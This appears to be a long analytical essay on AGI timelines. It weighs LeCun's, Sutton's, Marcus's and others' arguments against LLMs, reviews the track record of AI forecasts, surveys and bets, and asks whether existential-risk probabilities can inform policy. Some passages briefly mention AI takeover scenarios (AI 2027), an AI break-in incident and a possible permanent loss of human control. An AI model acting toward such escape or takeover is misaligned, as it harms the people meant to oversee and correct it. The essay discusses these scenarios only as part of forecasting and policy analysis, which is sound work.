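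The gap between the data a child receives and the data an LLM is trained on used to look much larger. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun estimated that the training text came to 20 terabytes and that the optic nerve carried 20 megabytes a second, which gave the child about fifty times as much data as the model. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* pointed to an estimate of roughly 2 megabytes a second, the rate LeCun now uses. Developers have also trained on more text, so the child now has less than twice as much data. A fiftyfold gap would suggest that LLMs are short of data, but a gap this small does not, so LeCun's case now depends on what kind of information text contains.

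Raw bytes are a poor measure of what anyone learns. Most of what a child sees is nearly identical to what they saw a moment before, while a sentence such as "unsupported objects fall" condenses many observations into a few bytes. When Fridman made this objection in the interview, LeCun replied that language is only a rough description of the world and that people do much of their thinking without it, as when they imagine turning a bottle on its side. That is plausible for handling objects. But people who are blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data and still grow up with ordinary human intelligence. They can touch, hear and move things, so a learner may well need contact with the world, but evidently not that much data from it.

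A comparison of words would support LeCun's argument better. A child who heard three words a second for all 16,000 waking hours would have heard about 170 million words by the age of four. An LLM trains on more than 100,000 times as many. Children therefore learn language from far fewer words, however much they also take in by sight. This is good evidence that LLMs learn inefficiently, but not that they will stop short of human ability, because a model trained on 20 trillion tokens need not learn as efficiently as a child.

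The premise that LLMs learn from text alone is also out of date. In 2024 LeCun dismissed the addition of images to LLMs as a set of "hacks" and said that developers did not train LLMs on video. Google's Gemini models now handle video as well as text, and Google owns YouTube, which holds far more than 16,000 hours of footage. LeCun's remaining objection is that the way LLMs learn from text does not work for video. An LLM can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame. A system that tries to predict the whole picture has to guess at details such as the texture of a carpet that the camera hasn't reached yet. LeCun said that his group had tried for ten years to learn good representations by reconstructing images and video, and had failed.

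Reinforcement learning also weakens the premise, because the model learns from the results of its own actions. LeCun has long regarded it as a poor source of information. In slides for an April 2022 colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that it provides a few bits for some samples, compared with millions of bits per sample for a system that learns to predict video. He compared it to the cherry on a cake that is mostly learning by prediction. But LLM developers use much the same approach, with prediction first and reinforcement learning last, and reinforcement learning has turned out to matter a great deal for mathematics and programming. LeCun also told Fridman that an intelligent system must be grounded in some reality, which could be simulated. A computer on which an agent runs programs and sees what happens is arguably a simple example, though LeCun would probably object that it is far more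 predictable than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

### World models and planning

More fundamentally, LeCun argues that LLMs lack abilities that any intelligent system needs. In 2024 he named four: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) had already proposed a design to supply them. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. The system then generates a series of possible actions, and a world model predicts the state that each would lead to. A cost module scores the predicted states, and an actor module picks the actions with the lowest cost. For a trip from New York to Paris, the system would plan at several levels, first choosing to fly and later working out how to get to the airport through traffic.

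His method for training the world model is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). The system takes a complete image or video and a version with parts missing, and an encoder turns each into a list of numbers that represents its content. A predictor then learns to work out the complete version's numbers from those of the incomplete one. Because it predicts these numbers instead of every pixel, the system can leave out details such as the carpet. According to PPC Land, a video version made much larger prediction errors when objects broke basic laws of physics, and a related system planned simple robot actions. These results are promising, but they come from narrow demonstrations and don't show that the approach leads to general-purpose autonomy any sooner.

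Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that in November 2025 LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that he was leaving the company after 12 years. LeCun now pursues this approach at AMI Labs.

LLM-based systems have worked out the effects of their actions in unfamiliar digital settings and planned accordingly, which is strong evidence against LeCun's position. A player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to discover what each action does before planning anything, and GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of them. Week-long software tasks also require planning in any ordinary sense of the word. LeCun's 2024 statement that LLMs "certainly can't plan" is now wrong as a general claim, though he was still saying much the same in May 2026, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026).

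LeCun's argument is stronger about the physical world, where the test is whether a robot running on an LLM can clear the table in a house it has never seen. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he granted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics. But he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that does a new task without training, or a car that drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. No method other than LLMs has produced such a robot or car either, including LeCun's own, so these failures show that physical competence is difficult for every current approach. That supports the distance claim for definitions of AGI that include physical work, but it is much weaker evidence that LLMs are the wrong starting point.

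Marcus thinks that the missing part is symbolic reasoning, and that developers need to combine neural networks with systems that apply explicit rules to variables, as ordinary software does. LeCun disagrees, and has argued that neural networks can develop symbols of their own. Marcus would be wrong if a neural network could reason reliably without such systems. Some evidence that one can came in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems by writing ordinary prose. But many of the most impressive systems of 2026 do pair an LLM with a symbolic tool, such as the proof checker that Axiom's agents used, and Marcus can fairly call these hybrids. If they are, developers added the missing part within a few years, and it is hard to see why the need for it would still make general-purpose AI a distant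 prospect.

### Learning on the job and from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has argued since 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had, rather than by how skilled it is. By his definition, a chess program that needs millions of games to reach a level a person reaches in a few hundred is highly skilled but not very intelligent. The ARC tests therefore use puzzles meant to be new to the player.

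If an LLM-based system learned such puzzles about as quickly as people do, that would count against the view that LLMs cannot adapt to anything new. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that. But Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account, and an LLM has already trained on trillions of tokens, perhaps including practice on similar games. This prior training matters a lot to a psychologist comparing minds, but less to an employer, or to an official worried about what an agent could do, because they mostly care whether the finished system can pick up a new task.

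Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs are a dead end because they learn to imitate what people would say rather than to predict what will happen. Animals learn throughout their lives by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. Sutton also doubted that a model trained on human text is a good base for this kind of learning. If he is right, reinforcement learning on top of an LLM should stall early, around the level of the people it imitates. It has not stalled so far in mathematics, where models have found errors in published proofs that experts had missed. Results are much weaker on tasks without a clear measure of success, and the prediction remains open there.

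Sutton is clearly right that an LLM's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so an agent that makes a mistake on Monday may repeat it on Friday. Keeping notes in a file and rereading them before each task helps, but this is more like leaving instructions for a series of temporary workers than gaining experience. METR's comparison of its human task times with those of a new hire is apt because agents, unlike people, largely remain new hires even after a few months.

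Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, gave this gap as one of his main reasons for expecting AGI to take about a decade. He told Patel in October 2025 that agents lacked continual learning and could not yet use a computer or handle different kinds of input well enough. He thought these problems were difficult but solvable, and based his estimate on his sense, after some fifteen years in the field, of how long such problems take.

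The clearest evidence against Karpathy's estimate would be an agent that steadily improved at one job over several months, without retraining by its developer, until it matched an experienced employee. No result described so far shows this, and Hong's finding that no model met Epoch's standard for its own staff suggests that such an agent would be a big step. Models' computer use has improved faster than a ten-year schedule would suggest, with GPT-6 Astra completing nearly three quarters of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0. But fast progress on one capability doesn't make the others easy, and the date depends on the slowest. Even so, a decade from October 2025 ends in 2035, well within the working lives of most officials now writing AI policy.

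### A proof that human-like AI is infeasible

All of these arguments leave open the possibility that some other method might work. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and claims to prove mathematically that no method, present or future, can feasibly produce human-like AI by learning from data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. Each item is a pair (s, b), where s describes a situation and b is something a person might do in it, and the pairs come from a probability distribution D. Ingenia has to find a program of at most a given length K that, with some reasonable probability, produces human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. In symbols, the program A must satisfy

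Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the subset that is human-like in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this standard very low so that a failure to meet it would be more informative.

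The proof links Ingenia's task to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples (x, y) and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to tell which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable, meaning that the time any method needs grows explosively with the size of the problem (on the usual assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently). Suppose that Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it never did, none does. She would have solved an intractable problem efficiently, which is a contradiction, so no such method can exist.

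Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human only until they are tested carefully. They add that building the mind piece by piece won't help, because efficiently building and combining all the pieces would mean solving the same intractable problem.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal description, but can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in the proof. The theorem therefore shows that no method learns efficiently from every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. Some of these distributions can't be learned efficiently, such as one in which b is a scrambled code computed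 from s. But human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. For instance, someone playing chess nearly always makes legal moves.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of human behaviour. The proof would then imply that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The 2012 network succeeded because its design suited natural images, and a design that suits human behaviour may also exist. Wilson and colleagues made a similar point about the no-free-lunch theorem.

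Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, since Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. The bound fails because they also made her task much harder by requiring her method to work on arbitrary distributions. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is intractable. Guerzhoy doubts that this can be done, though he doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

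Even a repaired proof would be limited evidence that current methods cannot reach general-purpose autonomy, because such autonomy does not require human-like behaviour. The best chess programs play quite unlike people and beat them easily. An agent could run a company's accounts, or break into its network, in ways that no person would think of.

### A missing idea and the date of AGI

The main claim that survives from these arguments is that LLMs alone will not suffice, which may well be true. Sceptics often treat this as equivalent to saying that AGI is far away, but that conclusion also requires an estimate of how long it will take to find the missing ideas.

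Sarma and colleagues group LeCun and Marcus with researchers who think that deep learning is a sound basis for AGI but not enough on its own. Those in the group who think a few targeted improvements will be enough expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while those who think it will take a more radical break expect it in the 2050s or later. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. So someone can accept his whole case against LLMs without expecting a long timeline.

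The time between a new AI design and its success has varied widely. LeCun built the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s, but researchers did not widely adopt it for more than twenty years because it needed faster chips and large collections of labelled images. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, appeared in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later. A new design could succeed sooner today because enormous data centres are already running and investors are eager to use them. AI systems that speed up research could also shorten the search for such a design.

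However, there may be more than one gap. Suppose three ideas are missing and researchers have an even chance of finding each within five years. If the searches are independent, the chance of having all three by then is only one in eight. Closing some gaps may also take years of engineering after the idea is found, as it did for driverless taxis, and robots may need data that nobody has yet collected. These are the best reasons for expecting a long wait, and they apply most strongly to physical work.

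These arguments don't show when general-purpose autonomy will arrive. An idea that nobody has had yet could be a year or several decades away, and the people searching for it can't tell which. If it runs on existing hardware, though, developers could build a powerful system very soon after finding a workable design.

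## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People have been publishing predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and many of those dates have passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of these predictions. It used a database of 257 AI predictions that researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had collected. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and if the predictor gave probabilities, he used the year by which they put the chance of human-level AI at 50 percent.

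Experts' dates for human-level AI were often fifty years apart, but many predictions put it 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. Armstrong and Sotala found this in 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

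Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell the experts' predictions from the non-experts'. This became their study's most famous finding, but it rests on a spreadsheet error, as the research group AI Impacts explained in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used a column that recorded how each predictor arrived at a date, and to have counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

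Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by field. People working on AGI put 54 percent of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The groups seem to differ, but the samples are small. The preference for dates about two decades away remains after the correction. Because the predictors were writing in different decades, this preference looks more like habit than knowledge.

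AGI researchers may also be optimistic mainly because optimists are more likely to join the field. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts lists this as one of the few plausible large biases, along with optimistic predictions being more likely to be published. The computer scientist Donald Michie avoided both problems in the 1970s by polling his colleagues. Most correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, whereas several published forecasts from before 1980 predicted dates that were too early.

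### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the largest modern surveys of AI researchers. In 2016, researchers' combined answers gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2058. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey from 2019, which put the date at 2060, although the people who took part in both surveys moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076. In 2022, the combined answers of 738 researchers again gave 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier date, 2047, from a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023.

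The forecast hardly moved in six years of rapid progress, then became 13 years earlier in little more than one. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and researchers seem to have been reacting to a product that anyone could try and that they had not anticipated. In 2016 they had expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but it did so about four years earlier.

Forecasts in the 2023 survey also varied greatly with the wording of the question. Some participants forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The median was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second, even though the second had moved 48 years earlier since the 2022 survey. Occupations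 are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that respondents also gave later dates for full automation in previous surveys. Perhaps people asked about "tasks" think of things a computer does, while people asked about "occupations" think of surgeons and plumbers. They may also be thinking of how long employers would take to replace their staff, although the question was about what machines could do. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, which shows how easy it is to read the question that way. People can cite the same survey for a distant AGI date (2116) or a nearer one (2047), depending on which they prefer.

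A smaller problem is that wording can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, as Sarma and colleagues report. Another is that each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. A median of 2047 therefore shows roughly what researchers think, but it is not a measurement.

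A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI. The Institute regularly questions a panel of experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

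The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the probability of that is 80 percent, the overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.5/0.8). The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so that year is about 2057. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. The Institute previously revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after critics found an error in how it had handled a question of this type.

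### Short-range forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the dates of many forecasts about particular AI abilities have passed. In 2022, the Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. It later scored the 38 questions that had been settled by then, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of them concerned AI test results, and both groups had thought the actual outcomes unlikely.

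| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since better LLMs could produce all of them. The chance of all four happening could therefore be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3 percent for superforecasters and 8.6 percent for experts. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. The forecasters probably made one large mistake, which was to underrate LLMs.

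The experts and superforecasters did not underestimate technology in general. The experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. These results are more believable because the Institute's business is forecasting, which gives it an interest in finding that forecasters are skilled.

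Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on its panel expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

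Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. Forecasts of revenue showed the same pattern as forecasts of test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

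Todd has a personal stake in this conclusion. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for the industry's hype. He is also on the Institute's panel, so he was assessing his own forecasts. In his favour, he lists his misses, and in both formal forecasts where the outcome fell outside his stated range, he had predicted much slower progress than occurred. However, eighteen months is a short period, and progress was unusually fast throughout. In early 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster trend would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

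He also gives a reason why forecasters tend to underestimate the pace of progress. Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects another two points next time will guess much too low, so an ability can still look distant shortly before AI gets good at it.

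The largest error concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the Institute's experts were more optimistic, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. According to Todd, OpenAI seems to have used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

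### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Critics saw it as extreme, but it contained many numbers that people could check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In July they revised the figure to about 75 percent.

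The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5. A separate group of forecasters also overestimated progress on that test, so the tendency of forecasts to underestimate AI progress has exceptions.

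Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario. They got the 65 percent figure by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over single predictions gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent, but they thought these were worse indicators and used the lower figure. Their graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace on the published graph, but at 104 percent of the pace their model actually implied.

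Progress can be about a third slower than a forecast predicted and the forecast can still be fairly close on the date. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the scenario's 2027 events would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This delay hardly matters for a government agency that needs five years to write a rule and hire people to enforce it.

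Their forecasts have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their main method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its programmers. They also began using other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

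In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

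The group wants an industry-wide pause, so an alarming forecast serves its cause, though its February grade worked against it. A model that assigns a probability of less than 4 percent to what then happens is also not a very good guide to the following year, whichever way it errs. The revised forecast is probably better treated as a serious possibility than as a schedule.

### Bets and deadlines

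The best-known predictions by optimists have a poor record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five prominent forecasts that have come due and counts only one as correct, the forecast of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would make radiologists obsolete within five years, but hospitals still employ them. Elon Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman wrongly predicted that agents would join the workforce that year.

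This seems to contradict Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. But the website picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and it counts a forecast as wrong whether the event comes a month late or never. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI seems to have solved one about nine months after the deadline, while the median researcher in the December 2024 survey was on course to be wrong by 28 years.

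Sceptics have made dated predictions as well. Brooks, who co-founded the robot company iRobot, published a long list on January 1, 2018 and has graded his predictions every year since. Many entries give the earliest year in which something could happen. For a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog, he gave 2048, and no such robot exists so far. *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* (Hiltzik, 2026) quotes him calling this "so much harder than most people imagine". Self-grading has obvious problems, but *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he failed to foresee.

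In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) explained that he would stop updating the full list because few of the remaining dates were close and many things had gone in directions nobody expected. He will still report each year on three areas of technology, along with newer predictions about topics such as humanoid robots and LLMs. The newer predictions, set out in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, cover only the period before 2036. Brooks sensibly makes no claim about what happens afterwards, so he is not predicting that AGI lies far beyond that date.

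In June 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) offered Musk a bet against his suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. Marcus had named five things that AI would still be unable to do by then. One was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which remains far off. Another was to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check, which Axiom's agents have now done, three years before the deadline.

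Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. Those odds favor Brundage only if AI has a better than 91 percent chance of succeeding, so he could easily lose the bet and still be right that AI was very close.

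In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. That is a good score, but predictions that something dramatic won't happen within a year or two are usually right. If AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, someone who always said "not this year" would be right nine times out of ten. Marcus did worse on mathematics, where the outcome was more surprising. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in the field, and Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

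### Whether "unpredictable" supports "far"

Sceptics often argue that AGI is far away because experts have been wrong about AI for seventy years. They are largely right about the record, but it is a reason to doubt predictions that AGI is far away as well as predictions that it is near. Someone who cannot predict when AGI will arrive cannot rule out that it will arrive soon.

Suppose a sceptic's best guess is that AGI is 30 years away, and the sceptic is about two-thirds confident that it will take between 15 and 60 years, a factor of two either way. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of AGI within five years is about 0.5 percent. Now suppose the sceptic looks at the record of past forecasts and decides that a factor of four is more realistic, which widens the range to between 7.5 and 120 years. The best guess is still 30 years, but the chance of AGI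 within five years rises to about 10 percent, and the chance that it takes more than 120 years rises from about 2 to 16 percent. A sceptic who accepts that forecasts are poor therefore has to assign more probability to both extremes, including the early arrival that would leave people unprepared.

Poor forecasts would support the view that AGI is distant only if most of them had been too early. Older published predictions did tend to be too early. But recent forecasts by experts and superforecasters about what AI can do on a computer have mostly been too late, and by more than the company leaders' forecasts were too early. This does not prove that AGI is near. In the Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relationship to people's views about long-term dangers such as human extinction, so the people who were right about test scores are not necessarily right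 about longer-range questions.

A sceptic can better answer that it is possible to rule out early dates without knowing the right one. Anyone who sees a building site with no foundations can tell that nobody will be living there next month, even without knowing when the building will be finished. If AGI needs several parts, it can't arrive before the last of them, so the sceptic needs only one part that is certain to take a long time, such as the ability to keep learning on the job or to handle unfamiliar objects. The sceptic can then call AGI unpredictable and still say, without contradiction, that it will not arrive within ten years.

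This argument is valid, but it assumes that the part is necessary and that it will take some minimum time. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between insight and "grind", which is progress through a lot of ordinary work. People can estimate fairly well how long grind, such as building foundations, will take, but nobody knows how to put a minimum on the time needed for an insight. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers, and they suggested that its age was a reason to doubt it was about to be solved. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026.

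### How well lower bounds have held

For work done entirely on a computer, confident statements that AI would need decades, or would first need some missing ability, have held up badly. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but the gap turned out to be small. He had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. In such cases, forecasters were often right that current systems lacked something, but wrong about how long it would be missing or whether AI needed it in the way people do.

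Lower bounds have held much better for physical work. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet that two forecasters would win if no more than one of several milestones occurred by the end of 2025. These included high scores in mathematics, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that drove itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. AI managed the mathematics in time, but no robot could reliably do the dishes. Brooks's caution about robots has also held up, and so far Marcus has been right that household robots would be mostly demonstrations.

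This difference makes sense because a robot has to be built, tested and repaired, and it cannot practise a million times overnight in a real kitchen. Much of this work is laborious and takes a minimum amount of time, which engineers can estimate. Adoption by employers is similar, and Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

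Everyone who said that AGI would not arrive before 2026 has been right, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such forecasts would be right every year until AGI arrived, however close it was. The reason behind a forecast can be tested by checking whether what the sceptic said was missing stayed missing for as long as the sceptic expected. By that test, sceptics have a good case that a machine able to do every job, including the physical ones, is unlikely in the next few years, but a much weaker case about an agent that needs only a computer and an internet connection.

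## Whether probabilities can be given for events without precedent

Forecasts about test scores can be checked often enough to show how good a forecaster is. But officials deciding on guardrails also want to know how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on people's estimates of that probability. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. If they are right, one of the main arguments for rules aimed at later systems fails, however soon those systems arrive.

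Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to one-off events such as a particular election or the first landing on Mars. But they object that the estimates for AI lack justification, which they say a government needs before it acts. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would rightly ask for their evidence.

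### Past cases, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can base a probability on past cases, on a model or on personal judgement. Insurers use past cases when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent.

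Choosing comparable past events is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, gives the example of a possible Greek exit from the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

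That seems right about extinction but too strong about the steps that might lead there. If incidents like the Hugging Face break-in recur, forecasters will be able to estimate how often they happen and how quickly people contain them. The step from a contained break-in to a permanent loss of control would still have no past cases.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model that assumes AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude,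 and that few independent researchers have tested these models. The models also estimate only when AGI might arrive, not what it would do.

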